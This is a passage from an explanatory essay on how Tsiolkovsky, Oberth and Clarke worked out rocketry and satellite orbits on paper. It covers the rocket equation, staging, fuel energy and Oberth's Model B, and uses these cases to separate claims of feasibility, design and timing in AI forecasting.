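# Spaceflight and communications satellites worked out on paper by Tsiolkovsky, Oberth and Clarke, and what they imply for AI forecasts

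## What has to be true for a rocket to reach orbit?

People worked out spaceflight on paper half a century before anyone put an object into orbit. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher in the Russian town of Kaluga, calculated in 1903 that a large rocket burning liquid fuel could go fast enough to circle the Earth. Hermann Oberth, a Romanian-German physicist, took the engineering further in 1923. In 1945 Arthur C. Clarke, an electronics officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, worked out how three satellites could relay radio and television to the whole globe. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, and in 1965 an American company launched a commercial one into the orbit Clarke had described. People who forecast AI capabilities also reason about machines that nobody has built yet, and the spaceflight papers give them a case where the outcome is known.

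Tsiolkovsky (1903), in *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines*, compared balloons, cannons and rockets as ways out of the atmosphere and derived how much speed a rocket can gain from the fuel it carries. Few people read the paper at the time. According to History of Information's *Tsiolkovsky Begins Modern Spaceflight Theory*, the authorities confiscated almost every copy of the journal issue because it also contained a revolutionary political article. Oberth (1923), in *The Rocket into Planetary Space*, set out to prove that machines that leave the atmosphere could be built with the technology of the day, and that better versions could carry people and leave the Earth for good. The book began as a doctoral thesis that was rejected in 1922, by Heidelberg according to History of Information's *From Oberth's "The Rocket in Interplanetary Space"*, or by Göttingen according to Eisenbibliothek's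 *Die Rakete zu den Planetenräumen*. Oberth paid for the book's publication himself. Clarke (1945) published *Extra-Terrestrial Relays* in four pages of Wireless World, a British radio magazine, with the rocket calculations in an appendix.

### Thrust without air

A rocket burns propellant and throws the gas out behind it. The total momentum (mass times velocity) of the rocket and the gas stays constant unless an outside force acts on them, so the rocket gains as much momentum forwards as the gas gains backwards. This does not depend on air. NASA's *Rocket Principles*, a guide for lay readers, compares the rocket to a skateboard whose rider jumps off. The board rolls away in the opposite direction, and air only slows it down.

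Oberth explained the same effect through pressure. Gas in a sealed vessel presses equally on opposite walls, so the vessel stays still. If one wall has a hole, the pressure on the opposite wall is no longer balanced, and the vessel moves away from the hole. The push comes entirely from the gas inside. Outside air hinders the rocket because the exhaust has to push it aside, so rockets work better in a vacuum. Tsiolkovsky was less certain about the effect of air. He thought the exhaust might get some support from it, but he also saw that outside pressure would stop the gas from expanding fully. He avoided the problem by calculating first for a rocket in empty space, far from any gravity.

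Suppose a 100 kg rocket, at rest in empty space, throws out 1 kg of gas at an exhaust velocity (the speed of the gas relative to the rocket) of 3 km/s. The rocket gains 30 metres per second. The next kilogram of gas has only 99 kg to push, so it adds slightly more, 30.3 metres per second, and the gains keep growing as the rocket gets lighter. The rocket's speed does not weaken the push, because the gas always leaves at 3 km/s relative to the rocket. With enough propellant, a rocket can therefore exceed its own exhaust velocity.

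### Speed and height

A satellite is always falling. Near the ground, a dropped object falls about 4.9 metres in its first second. Because the Earth is round, its surface also drops about 4.9 metres below a level line over 7.9 km. If an object moves sideways at 7.9 km/s with no air to slow it, the ground curves away as fast as the object falls, so it never lands and needs no engine to keep going.

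The general formula takes one line to derive. A body that moves in a circle of radius r at speed v must accelerate towards the centre at v²/r. Gravity supplies an acceleration of GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant and M the mass of the Earth. Setting the two equal gives

v = √(GM/r)

For the Earth, GM is 3.986 × 10¹⁴ m³/s² and the radius is 6.371 × 10⁶ m, so v, the orbital velocity, is about 7,910 m/s. The mass of the satellite does not appear in the formula, so a space station needs the same speed as a bolt. Clarke rounded the figure to 8 km/s and gave the time for one circuit as about 90 minutes.

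Escape velocity is the speed a body needs to leave the Earth for good. At that speed, each kilogram's kinetic energy, ½v², equals the energy needed to climb out of the Earth's gravity, GM/r. This gives v = √(2GM/r), which is √2 times orbital velocity and about 11.2 km/s at the Earth's surface.

A rocket needs much more energy to reach orbital speed than to reach orbital height. Lifting one kilogram to 200 km takes about 1.9 million joules, while giving it the speed to stay there takes about 30 million, sixteen times as much. Tsiolkovsky calculated that, without air resistance, a projectile leaving the ground at about 2.45 km/s would climb to 300 km. It would then fall straight back. A German V-2 missile did much the same in a test flight on 20 June 1944, reaching 174.6 km before coming down, according to Guinness World Records' *First man-made object to enter space*.

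Farther out, gravity is weaker and a satellite needs less speed to stay up. At about 42,000 km from the Earth's centre, the formula gives 3.1 km/s, and one circuit takes a day. In a geostationary orbit, which is at this distance above the equator, a satellite turns with the Earth and stays over one spot. A rocket still has to do more work to reach this orbit than a low one, because it has to climb farther.

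### Propellant and stages

A flight's velocity budget is the sum of every change of speed it requires, including what the rocket loses on the way. Air resistance causes some of the loss, and gravity causes more because it pulls the rocket back for as long as the engine burns. Tsiolkovsky described the extreme case, in which a rocket whose thrust only equals its weight hangs motionless until its propellant runs out and then falls. Clarke allowed 2 km/s on top of orbital velocity for air resistance and course corrections, and corrected for gravity separately.

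A rocket's exhaust velocity and mass ratio determine whether it can meet its velocity budget. The mass ratio is the rocket's mass before burning its propellant divided by its mass afterwards. The V-2 weighed 12.5 tonnes at launch and 3.8 tonnes after burning its 8.7 tonnes of propellant, so its mass ratio was 3.3. Tsiolkovsky preferred to divide the mass of the propellant by the mass of everything else, which gives 2.3 for the V-2. This propellant ratio is always one less than the mass ratio.

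Tsiolkovsky derived the rocket equation, in which the speed a rocket gains equals its exhaust velocity multiplied by the natural logarithm of its mass ratio. The required mass ratio therefore grows exponentially with speed. A rocket needs a mass ratio of 2.7 to reach a speed equal to its exhaust velocity, 7.4 to reach twice that speed, and 20 to reach three times that speed. Clarke put the exhaust velocity of the liquid-fuel rockets of his day at 2 to 2.5 km/s. With the V-2's mass ratio, such a rocket would reach 2.4 to 3 km/s before losses, roughly a third of the speed an orbit requires.

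A better rocket, with an exhaust velocity of 3 km/s, needs a mass ratio of 20 to meet a velocity budget of 9 km/s, so out of 100 tonnes at launch only 5 may remain at the end. Suppose its tanks and engines weigh a tenth as much as its propellant, which is far lighter than the V-2's construction. The 95 tonnes of propellant would then need 9.5 tonnes of tanks and engines, nearly twice the 5 tonnes allowed. Even with no payload, the rocket would reach only 7.2 km/s of the 9 km/s it needs.

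The solution is to drop the empty tanks. If the same 100 tonnes is divided between two rockets, one on top of the other, with the same fuel and materials, each has to add 4.5 km/s and needs a mass ratio of only about 4.5. The lower rocket burns 78 tonnes of propellant and falls away with its 8 tonnes of empty metal. The upper one starts with the remaining 14.5 tonnes, burns 11.3, and reaches orbit with about 2 tonnes of payload. This is a multistage rocket, which Clarke called a "step-rocket", and practically everything that has reached orbit has depended on one.

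Clarke had already suggested a crude version in *Peacetime Uses for V2* (1945), a letter to the same magazine, Wireless World. He proposed replacing the missile's warhead with a one-ton rocket that would carry about 100 pounds of instruments to orbital velocity. By the rocket equation, with an exhaust velocity of 2.5 km/s and no losses, the upper rocket's tanks, engine and controls could weigh only some 75 kg. Relative to the propellant they held, that is about a quarter of what the V-2's weighed. Stacking rockets was the right idea, but two stages of that kind were too few for the engineering of 1945. In 1949 American engineers fired a small rocket from the top of a V-2, and it climbed to 393 km but did not reach orbit, according to NASA's *First Human-Made Object to Enter Space*.

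### From the papers to the satellites

The satellite dates below come from Whalen's *Communications Satellites*, a history published by NASA, and Wainscott's *The Syncom III Launch*, a NASA engineering report.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1903 | Tsiolkovsky publishes his paper on reaction machines |
| 1923 | Oberth publishes *The Rocket into Planetary Space* |
| 1944 | A V-2 becomes the first rocket to reach space |
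| 1945 | Clarke publishes *Extra-Terrestrial Relays* |
| 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first satellite |
| 1963 | Syncom II circles the Earth once a day, in a tilted orbit |
| 1964 | Syncom III becomes the first satellite to stay above one spot |
| 1965 | Early Bird becomes the first commercial communications satellite |

The entry for 1944 depends on where space begins. The V-2 flight of that June easily passed the usual boundary of 100 km, but NASA calls the two-stage rocket of 1949 the first object in space. Syncom II circled the Earth once a day, but its booster was too weak to bring its orbit into line with the equator, so from the ground it traced a figure of eight instead of staying fixed in the sky.

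### Possible, workable, and by when

A writer describing a machine that does not exist yet may be claiming that it is possible, that a particular design will work, or that someone will build it by a certain date. These claims need different evidence, and a writer can be right about one and wrong about another.

A feasibility claim requires only that at least one workable design exists, so the author can leave out many details. Oberth said openly that he did not intend to describe a particular machine in full, and he chose simplifications that counted against him. He reasoned that if a rocket with the most unfavourable exhaust velocity still reached the required speed and height, a real one surely would. Tsiolkovsky was less careful, and admitted that his figure for the energy of hydrogen and oxygen was somewhat exaggerated. But he also claimed less than Oberth. He wrote that the problem needed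 a thousand times more work than he had done, and that he wanted to point out "the feasibility of a solution". Oberth held that the science and technology of 1923 were already enough for a rocket to leave the atmosphere.

A claim that a particular design will work is correct only if the weights, the cooling, the steering and everything else are right together. Clarke's V-2 with a one-ton rocket on top doesn't meet this standard. To a lesser degree, neither does his relay station, which he imagined with living quarters and a crew relieved by regular rocket flights, whereas the Syncom satellites had nobody on board. Neither case shows that satellites or radio relays in orbit are impossible, because something can be feasible even if one design for it fails. To refute a claim of feasibility, a critic has to show that every design must fail, which usually means finding a limit in physics.

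Forecasting a date, unlike showing feasibility, depends on money, wars, and what governments and companies want. Tsiolkovsky's 1903 argument for feasibility needed no date. Oberth thought that spaceflight might become profitable within a few decades, under certain economic conditions. Clarke was more definite in his letter. He expected the first satellite probably within five or ten years, and the relay in a 24-hour orbit "perhaps half a century ahead". Sputnik took twelve years and Syncom III nineteen, so his forecast was a little too early for the satellite and some thirty years too late for the relay. The letter gave the orbital speed and the 24-hour orbit correctly, but Clarke could not have worked out from them when anyone would pay for the rockets.

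Rockets did reach orbit, and satellites do relay radio around the world. Tsiolkovsky, Oberth and Clarke could still have been right about this by luck, since many people who calculated nothing have imagined machines that somebody later built. Which of the three men's claims were right, those about possibility, design or dates, and what about their calculations made them right?

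## What did Tsiolkovsky prove in 1903?

Tsiolkovsky proved how much speed a rocket gains from a given amount of propellant, and he showed that hydrogen and oxygen hold enough energy to bring a rocket to orbital velocity. He did not prove that anyone could build such a rocket, because he never worked out what its tanks and engines would weigh. His paper begins with the more modest problem of lifting scientific instruments above the atmosphere.

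### Balloons and cannons

Unmanned balloons had by then carried instruments a little over 20 km up. Tsiolkovsky asked what it would take to reach 27 km, where he put the density of the air at a fiftieth of its value at sea level. To lift 1 kg of instruments there, a balloon needs a volume of 100 cubic metres and so about 103 square metres of skin. If the balloon also weighs 1 kg, each square metre of skin can weigh only 10 grams, whereas a square metre of cigarette paper weighs 50. A bigger balloon can have a thicker skin, because its volume grows faster than its surface, and Tsiolkovsky thought that a balloon 58 metres across would be very expensive but not impossible. It would still get no higher than 27 km, and he put the top of the atmosphere at 200 to 300 km, based on observations of shooting stars.

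The figure of 27 km depended on the fabrics of 1903. Synthetic materials have since made much better balloons possible, according to an editorial note in Tsiolkovsky's *Selected Works* (2006). But no balloon can leave the atmosphere, whatever its fabric, because it needs the surrounding air to hold it up.

A cannon shell needs no air. Tsiolkovsky imagined a barrel 300 metres long, standing beside the Eiffel Tower, and a shell that has to climb 300 km. Without air resistance, a shell that is to reach a height h must leave the muzzle at a speed of √(2gh), where g is the acceleration of gravity. For 300 km this is about 2,450 m/s, twice what the guns of the time achieved. If the gas pushes the shell evenly along a barrel of length L, everything inside the shell becomes heavier by the factor

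W/g = h/L + 1

where W is the acceleration that produces this apparent weight. With a height of 300 km and a barrel of 300 metres, the factor is 1,001. For about a quarter of a second, a one-kilogram instrument would press on its support as if it weighed a tonne. A longer barrel would be gentler, but nobody could build one long enough for delicate instruments, let alone for people. To give a shell orbital velocity, the same barrel would have to accelerate it at more than 10,000 times the acceleration of gravity.

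Tsiolkovsky also objected to the cannon because its shell moves fastest at the bottom of the atmosphere, where the air is thickest, and he doubted that the shell could return safely. A rocket starts slowly, speeds up as the air thins, and spreads its acceleration over minutes, so its designer can choose a force that instruments and passengers will survive.

### Deriving the rocket equation

The machine he proposed was a long metal chamber with room for a crew, carrying liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen on either side of a partition. The two liquids meet at the narrow end of a pipe and burn there, and the hot gas rushes out of the wide end. Such a machine loses most of its mass in flight. The usual formulas of mechanics do not apply to it, as the Soviet editors of the *Collected Works of K. E. Tsiolkovskiy* (1954) explain, because they assume that a body's mass stays the same. Tsiolkovsky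 dealt with this by considering one tiny puff of gas at a time. He used these symbols:

- M₁: the mass of the rocket without propellant, including its crew, tanks and engine
- M₂: the mass of all the propellant at the start
- M: the mass of the propellant still on board at a given moment
- V: the speed of the rocket
- V₁: the exhaust velocity, which he took to be constant

He began with a rocket in empty space, whose mass at a given moment is M₁ + M. The rocket throws out a small puff of gas, so the propellant on board changes by a small negative amount, dM, and the rocket's speed rises by dV. Conservation of momentum then gives

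(M₁ + M) dV = −V₁ dM

Dividing both sides by the rocket's mass gives

dV = −V₁ dM / (M₁ + M)

The gain in speed therefore depends on what fraction of its current mass the rocket throws out. Losing one per cent of its mass always adds one per cent of the exhaust velocity, whether the rocket is full or nearly empty. Adding up all these small gains is an integration, and the sum of many small fractional changes is a natural logarithm. Starting from rest with all its propellant, the rocket has reached this speed by the time M is left:

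V = V₁ ln[(M₁ + M₂) / (M₁ + M)]

When the propellant runs out, M is zero, and the final speed is

V = V₁ ln(1 + M₂/M₁)

This is the rocket equation. M₂/M₁ is the propellant ratio, and the whole expression in brackets is the mass ratio. (Tsiolkovsky left out the minus sign at the start and put the signs right at the end, remarking that the rocket and the gas move in opposite directions.)

Tsiolkovsky concluded from the formula that a rocket's final speed does not depend on how quickly or evenly the propellant burns, as long as the gas leaves at a constant speed. Size makes no difference either, so a rocket ten times heavier, with ten times the propellant, ends up just as fast. The speed has no upper limit, although a rocket must square its mass ratio to double it. He could derive all this from the conservation of momentum and a constant exhaust velocity, without experimenting with rockets.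 But to calculate speeds in kilometres per second, he needed a value for the exhaust velocity, V₁.

### The energy in the fuel

No hydrogen engine existed in 1903, so nobody had measured the exhaust velocity of one, but chemists had measured the heat of the reaction between hydrogen and oxygen. Forming 1 kg of water releases 3,825 kilocalories, or about 16 million joules. If all of this heat becomes kinetic energy of the exhaust, which is ½V₁² per kilogram, the exhaust velocity V₁ is about 5,700 m/s.

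Tsiolkovsky gave a physical reason for assuming that nearly all the heat would become motion. Gas that expands into a vacuum cools as it speeds up. In a long enough pipe, the steam would cool until it condensed into a fog of droplets, and by then it would have turned almost all its heat into motion. He expected small losses from friction and heat escaping from the pipe.

He also checked whether another fuel could do better. Silicon burning in oxygen releases almost as much heat as hydrogen, 3,654 kilocalories per kilogram of product, but the product is silica, which does not readily vaporize and so cannot drive a rocket. Carbon releases 2,204 kilocalories, which by the same arithmetic gives an exhaust velocity of 4.3 km/s. He knew of no reaction that did better than hydrogen and oxygen. He speculated that undiscovered lighter elements might, but he based none of his results on them.

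Real engines fall well short of 5,700 m/s. A good hydrogen engine reaches about 4,400 m/s in a vacuum, which means it turns roughly 60% of the heat in Tsiolkovsky's calculation into motion of the exhaust. His figure is therefore a ceiling, and the propellant ratios he calculated from it are minimums. If these minimums had been absurdly large, he would have shown that hydrogen and oxygen could not take a rocket to orbit. They were small, so his calculation did not rule out spaceflight, but the margin was smaller than he supposed.

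### What the formula gave

The table combines two tables from Tsiolkovsky's paper. The last column repeats his calculation with the exhaust velocity of a real hydrogen engine. None of the speeds allows for gravity or air resistance.

| Propellant ratio | Final speed at 5.7 km/s exhaust | What that speed is enough for | Energy passed to the rocket | Final speed at 4.4 km/s exhaust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
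| 0.1 | 0.54 km/s | a climb to 15 km | 9% | 0.42 km/s |
| 1 | 3.9 km/s | leaving the Moon | 48% | 3.0 km/s |
| 3 | 7.9 km/s | almost enough to orbit the Earth | 64% | 6.1 km/s |
| 4 | 9.2 km/s | | 65% | 7.1 km/s |
| 6 | 11.1 km/s | almost enough to leave the Earth for good | 63% | 8.6 km/s |
| 193 | 30.0 km/s | matching the Earth's speed around the Sun | 14% | 23.2 km/s |

At the exhaust velocity Tsiolkovsky assumed, a rocket with a propellant ratio of 3 very nearly reaches orbital velocity, and one with a ratio of 6 very nearly reaches escape velocity. At a real exhaust velocity of 4.4 km/s, the ratio for orbit rises to about 5. Gravity and air resistance typically take away another 1.5 km/s during the ascent, so the rocket needs about 9.4 km/s in total and a ratio of about 7.5. Because the relationship is exponential, an exhaust less than a quarter slower than Tsiolkovsky assumed, together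 with these losses, more than doubles the propellant.

The fourth column shows what share of the fuel's energy ends up as motion of the rocket. Tsiolkovsky divided the rocket's kinetic energy, ½M₁V², by the energy of the propellant, ½M₂V₁², and used the rocket equation to replace V:

efficiency = (M₁/M₂) × [ln(1 + M₂/M₁)]²

A slow rocket wastes most of its energy, because the exhaust gas carries it away backwards at almost the full exhaust velocity. When the rocket moves forwards about as fast as it expels the gas backwards, the gas comes almost to rest in space and the rocket keeps nearly all the energy. At still higher speeds, the gas follows the rocket forwards and carries energy away again. Over a whole flight, the efficiency peaks at about 65%, with a propellant ratio close to 4, and it stays above 50% for ratios between 2 and 10.

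Orbit and escape both fall near this peak, which explains how the fuel can supply enough energy. A kilogram of hydrogen and oxygen releases 16 million joules, only about half the kinetic energy of a kilogram in orbit, but the propellant does not have to reach orbit itself. Three kilograms of it release 48 million joules, and 64% of that is about 31 million, the kinetic energy one kilogram needs in orbit.

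### Gravity and the way back

These speeds hold for a rocket in empty space. To allow for gravity, Tsiolkovsky wrote p for the acceleration that the engine would produce on its own. He kept it constant by letting the thrust fall as the rocket got lighter. In empty space the rocket needs a time of V/p to reach its final speed V. In a vertical climb, its actual acceleration over the same time is only p − g, so it reaches

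V₂ = V(1 − g/p)

If the acceleration from thrust, p, equals gravity, g, the rocket gains no speed, and with a propellant ratio of 6 it would hover for 19 minutes. If p is ten times g, the same rocket loses a tenth of its speed to gravity, reaching 9,990 m/s instead of 11,100 after burning for less than two minutes and climbing 565 km. A 70 kg passenger would weigh as much as 700 kg does on the ground, and Tsiolkovsky suggested that passengers lie in a bath of liquid to survive this. If p were three times g, the rocket would lose a third of its speed in a vertical climb.

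Tsiolkovsky found that a rocket loses less energy on a tilted path than in a vertical climb. In horizontal flight, only a small part of the thrust has to hold the rocket up. If the thrust gives an acceleration p, the share of energy lost is g/p in a vertical climb and (g/p)² in horizontal flight. When p is ten times g, those losses are 10% and 1%, and a path 14.5 degrees above the horizontal loses 3.4%. A tilted path is longer and passes through more air, but this matters little because he estimated the work against air resistance at less than 1% of the work of lifting the rocket. When p is three times g, the rocket loses only about 6% of its speed in horizontal flight, compared with a third in a vertical climb. Rockets bound for orbit now tilt over soon after launch. Tsiolkovsky also noted that an oblique ascent could be used to set up a permanent observatory that circles the Earth like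 the Moon.

Coming back with the engine alone is far more expensive, because the rocket must first lift the propellant with which it will brake. If a propellant ratio of q gives a rocket a certain speed, gaining that speed and then cancelling it takes a ratio of

(1 + q)² − 1

For 10 km/s, q is about 5, and the round trip needs a ratio of 35. Tsiolkovsky called the supplies for the highest speeds impossibly large. In a manuscript of 1924, he proposed avoiding the need for most of this propellant by letting the atmosphere slow the returning ship. The rocket engineer Mikhail Tikhonravov pointed this out in his preface to Tsiolkovsky (1967), a Soviet collection of the works on spaceflight.

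### What he left unproved

The rocket equation gives the same answer whatever M₁ consists of. But M₁ includes the tanks, pumps, engine and crew, and Tsiolkovsky's results describe a real rocket only if all of these fit within the small mass not taken up by propellant. He discussed the tanks in a single passage, where he argued that they can be light because liquid hydrogen and oxygen stay cold while they evaporate freely, and so press only lightly on the tank walls. The argument is sound, but he gave no wall thickness or weight.

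Tsiolkovsky used the maximum exhaust velocity and ignored the losses, which made the hardest part of the engineering, keeping the rocket light, look much easier than it was. At a propellant ratio of 3, the tanks and engines must weigh less than a third as much as the propellant to leave any mass for a crew. At 5 the limit is a fifth, and at 7.5, the realistic figure for orbit, it is about 13%. With its warhead but without propellant, the V-2 weighed 44% as much as the propellant it had carried.

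He also had no tested way to protect the pipe from heat. He wrote that parts of it might melt or burn away, and suggested a heat-resistant lining, a jacket of circulating liquid metal, or passing the cold propellants around the pipe before they burned. For steering he listed a magnetic needle, a lens that follows the Sun, and a pair of rapidly spinning discs, but he did not work out a mechanism for any of them. Some of the details were wrong. For example, he had read that iron gets stronger at the temperature of liquid air, and he recommended metals with that property. In 1927 a German writer, R. Lademann, pointed out that iron was unsuitable. Tsiolkovsky answered that he had only repeated what he had read and that the pipe would never get that cold anyway. The mistake would have spoiled one pipe design, but it did not affect the rocket equation or the energy of hydrogen.

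Tsiolkovsky admitted that "a thousand times more work than I have done must be invested" in the problem. That wording comes from his 1924 reissue, which Tikhonravov chose to reprint because Tsiolkovsky had complained that the first printing was extremely careless. The translation in the *Selected Works*, which seems to follow the 1903 version, has "a hundred times more".

### The rocket trains of 1929

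He calculated figures for the structure 26 years later, in *Cosmic Rocket Trains*. A train was several identical rockets coupled in a line. The front one fires first and pulls the others along. When its fuel is nearly gone, it uncouples, steers out of the way and glides back to the ground, and the next one fires. Only the last rocket goes into space.

Each rocket in Tsiolkovsky's example is 30 metres long and 3 metres wide, with metal walls 2 mm thick. The shell weighs 4.5 tonnes and its contents, including a tonne for the crew, weigh another 4.5. The rocket carries 27 tonnes of fuel, so its propellant ratio is 3. Without the crew, the structure weighs 30% as much as the fuel, close to what the V-2's builders achieved. This assumption was far more cautious than anything in the 1903 paper. He was also more cautious about exhaust speed, using 3 km/s for petroleum and assuming half the energy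 was lost.

A single rocket of this kind reaches only 4.2 km/s, about half of what it needs. In a train of y rockets, the leader has to pull all the others with their tanks still full, and the gain from burning its fuel is

V₁ ln[1 + M₂ / (yM₁ + (y − 1)M₂)]

The gain in speed is small while the train is long and grows as rockets drop away. Adding up the gains, Tsiolkovsky found that the last rocket of a pair reaches 5.6 km/s, the last of five reaches 7.5, and the last of seven reaches 8.2, which is enough for orbit if losses are ignored. A single rocket with the same exhaust would need about 14 times its own weight in fuel to go that fast, while none of the seven carries more than three times its own weight in fuel. The train of seven has a starting mass of 252 tonnes and brings 9 tonnes to orbital velocity.

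Not all his figures agree. Elsewhere in the same work he estimated the final speed of a five-rocket train at 12.6 km/s, but his own logarithmic formula gives about 10 km/s for the same fuel. He based the estimate on a rough rule that two coupled rockets accelerate half as fast as one, three a third as fast, and so on. He also wrote that a single rocket would need at least four times its weight in fuel to reach 8 km/s. The editors of the *Selected Works* mistakenly add in a footnote that modern propellants need much less. At an exhaust speed of 4.4 km/s, the ratio is just over 5.

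The train was an awkward design. A five-rocket version, 150 metres long, would have had to accelerate for hundreds of kilometres along a track up a mountainside. Tsiolkovsky had the front rocket pull the others because he thought a long train would hold together better under tension than compression. Engineers have since put the largest rocket at the bottom, where it pushes the rest.

The idea of dropping empty rockets on the way up was already old in 1929. Firework makers had used stages for at least 200 years, according to a history by Wernher von Braun and Frederick Ordway that History of Information quotes. Von Braun and Ordway credit Tsiolkovsky with the first sophisticated analysis. That is generous if they mean the 1929 paper, because Oberth had published a two-stage design in 1923. In the winter of 1934–35, Tsiolkovsky worked out an alternative that he preferred to the rocket train.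 A group of rocket planes would fly together and pump fuel from one to another, so that fewer and fewer would continue, each with full tanks.

### Other derivations

Several people derived the rocket equation independently of Tsiolkovsky. William Moore, a mathematician at the Royal Military Academy in Woolwich, outlined it in a journal article of 1810 and developed it in *A Treatise on the Motion of Rockets* (1813). He was interested in rockets as weapons, and printed the treatise with an essay on naval gunnery. Tsiolkovsky dated his own formula 10 May 1897, six years before he published it. Also in 1897, the Russian mathematician Ivan Meshchersky published a thesis on the motion of bodies whose mass changes, according to the biographical article *Konstantin Tsiolkovsky*. The rocket equation is a special case of Meshchersky's equation.

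The French aircraft designer Robert Esnault-Pelterie published the equation in 1913 and used it to calculate the energy needed to travel to the Moon and the nearer planets. He was less hopeful than Tsiolkovsky about chemical fuels and looked to radium as an energy source instead. Oberth derived the equation around 1920, before writing his book.

Robert Goddard, an American physicist, derived the rocket equation in 1912 and published his results in *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* (1919). He wanted to know how small a rocket could be and still lift a given load to a given height through the air. This was harder than Tsiolkovsky's problem because climbing too slowly wastes propellant on gravity and climbing too fast wastes it on air resistance, so Goddard had to look for the best speed at each height. He also did the experiment missing from the 1903 paper. He fired charges of smokeless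 powder in steel chambers with flared nozzles, some of them in a vacuum, and measured exhaust velocities of up to about 2.4 km/s. At that exhaust velocity, a single rocket needs a propellant ratio of about 25 to reach orbital velocity, even before losses, compared with the 3 that Tsiolkovsky had calculated.

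## What did Oberth's rocket designs add?

Tsiolkovsky's formulas gave the share of a rocket's mass that has to be propellant, but he never worked out whether the tanks, pumps and engines could be built within the remaining mass. Oberth tried to show that they could. *The Rocket into Planetary Space* contains two designs, Model B for instruments and Model E for people, and gives the weights, fuels and flight plan for each.

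The book defends four propositions: machines can climb above the atmosphere, improved ones can go fast enough not to fall back, they can carry people safely, and they may become profitable. Oberth's evidence gets weaker from one proposition to the next. He supported the first with Model B, the second with the rocket equation and Model E, the third with arguments about what a passenger could bear, and the fourth with some estimates of cost. The first part of the book covers formulas, the second construction and the third prospects. He limited the third part to brief hints because its subjects "still lie rather far off".

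Oberth left out his best technical solutions because the law did not protect them and he feared that others would take them. Readers had to trust that these solutions existed. He admitted that other parts of the designs were provisional and might need years of experiments.

### Model B

*The Problem of Space Travel* (Noordung, 1995) describes both machines and gives Oberth's figures for them. The engineer Herman Potočnik published the original in 1929 under the pen name Noordung, and the 1995 date is that of NASA's translation.

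In Model B, an upper stage that burns hydrogen with oxygen sits in the nose of a much larger stage that burns alcohol with oxygen. Together they are 5 metres long and 56 cm wide, and weigh 544 kg. The tip holds a parachute, and the instruments sit below the hydrogen tank. Movable fins at the tail steer the rocket while there is air for them to work on. A booster 2 metres high, 1 metre wide and weighing 220 kg gives the rocket its first push.

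In Oberth's design, airships carry the rocket to 5,500 metres and launch it from there. The booster lifts it to 7,700 metres, accelerates it to 500 m/s and drops away. The alcohol stage then burns and drops away, and the hydrogen stage takes over. Fifty-six seconds after launch, it is climbing at 5,140 m/s. It coasts up to about 2,000 km and comes back by parachute.

The height is about right. If the engine stops 100 km up, a body climbing at 5,140 m/s reaches almost 1,900 km. But it falls back, because it is climbing straight up at only two-thirds of orbital speed. Model B could support Oberth's first proposition but not his second.

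The rocket equation gives a check on the booster. At the start it pushes 764 kg, its own 220 and the 544 above it. Noordung gave the exhaust velocity of Oberth's alcohol engines as 1,530 to 1,700 m/s. Even if the booster were nothing but propellant, the mass ratio would be 764/544, or 1.40, and the gain in speed at the higher exhaust velocity would be

1,700 × ln(1.40) ≈ 577 m/s

The booster needs slightly more than that. It takes about nine seconds to climb 2,200 metres and reach 500 m/s, and gravity takes away 86 m/s during the climb, so the booster needs 586 m/s in total. On these figures it falls just short, even with weightless tanks and no air resistance. With an exhaust velocity of 2,000 m/s, it would need 194 kg of propellant, leaving 26 kg for everything else, which is tight but no longer impossible.

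Oberth was too pessimistic about alcohol, since Clarke put the exhaust velocity of the liquid-fuel rockets of 1945 at 2,000 to 2,500 m/s. Oberth was also cautious about hydrogen, expecting 3,800 to 4,200 m/s, a little less than a good modern engine reaches. Unlike Tsiolkovsky's errors, Oberth's led him to underestimate his rockets.

After the booster drops off, the two upper stages have to add 4,640 m/s, or about 5,100 m/s including the loss to gravity. A single alcohol rocket with an exhaust velocity of 1,700 m/s would need a mass ratio of 20. If an alcohol stage and a hydrogen stage each provide half of that speed, the alcohol stage needs a mass ratio of 4.5 and the hydrogen stage, with an exhaust velocity of 4,000 m/s, needs only 1.9.

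### How fast to climb

Like Goddard, Oberth used the idea of a best climbing speed, at which a rocket uses the least propellant to overcome gravity and air resistance combined. A simple version takes a few lines to derive.

Suppose a rocket of mass m climbs at a steady speed v, with an exhaust velocity c. Its engine has to overcome the weight, mg, and the air resistance, which is roughly kv², where k depends on the rocket's shape and the density of the air. Each metre of climb takes 1/v seconds, so the propellant burned per metre is

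(mg/v + kv) / c

As the rocket speeds up, the first term shrinks and the second grows. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when the air resistance equals the rocket's weight. Since the air thins with height, the best speed rises as the rocket climbs.

For the 544 kg Model B, with a drag coefficient of 0.3 (a reasonable value for a pointed body), the formula gives a best speed of about 340 m/s at sea level and 520 m/s at 7,700 metres. The booster was to reach 500 m/s at that height, so it would have brought the rocket almost to its best speed before the main engines lit. The formula leaves out the propellant needed to speed up, and Oberth acknowledged that a rocket flying at his chosen speed does not use its fuel quite as efficiently as possible. This was another simplification that counted against him.

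The same reasoning explains the airships. A rocket twice as long as another of the same shape weighs eight times as much but meets the air with only four times the area, so air resistance slows it less. Small rockets therefore gain the most from starting at 5,500 metres, where the air is only a little over half as dense as at sea level. Model E was big enough to start at sea level.

Oberth chose alcohol for the lower part of the flight, despite its slower exhaust, and saved liquid hydrogen for the last stage. Liquid hydrogen is so light that hydrogen and oxygen together take up more than twice as much room as the same weight of alcohol and oxygen. A hydrogen rocket is therefore bulky for its weight, which is a serious drawback in thick air but not above it.

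### Light tanks

To find out whether a mass ratio of 4.5 is easy or hopeless, a designer has to choose a material, a pressure and a shape, and add up the weights.

Oberth gave his tanks very thin walls and relied on internal pressure to keep them stiff, as in an airship without a frame. As a tank emptied, some of the remaining liquid would evaporate and keep up the pressure. Many metals turn brittle at the temperatures of liquid oxygen (about −183 °C) and liquid hydrogen (about −253 °C), so he chose soft ones, copper for the oxygen tank and lead for the hydrogen tank.

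The standard formula for a thin cylinder under pressure shows what this saves. If the pressure inside is p, the wall can bear a stress σ, and the densities of the metal and the liquid are ρₘ and ρₗ, then, leaving out the ends of the tank,

mass of wall / mass of liquid = 2pρₘ / (σρₗ)

The radius cancels, so the ratio of a tank's weight to the weight of its contents doesn't depend on its size. If the stress in the metal is 70 million pascals, a copper tank holding oxygen at two atmospheres above the outside pressure weighs about 4.5% as much as the oxygen. At twenty atmospheres it weighs 45% as much, which makes the rocket far too heavy.

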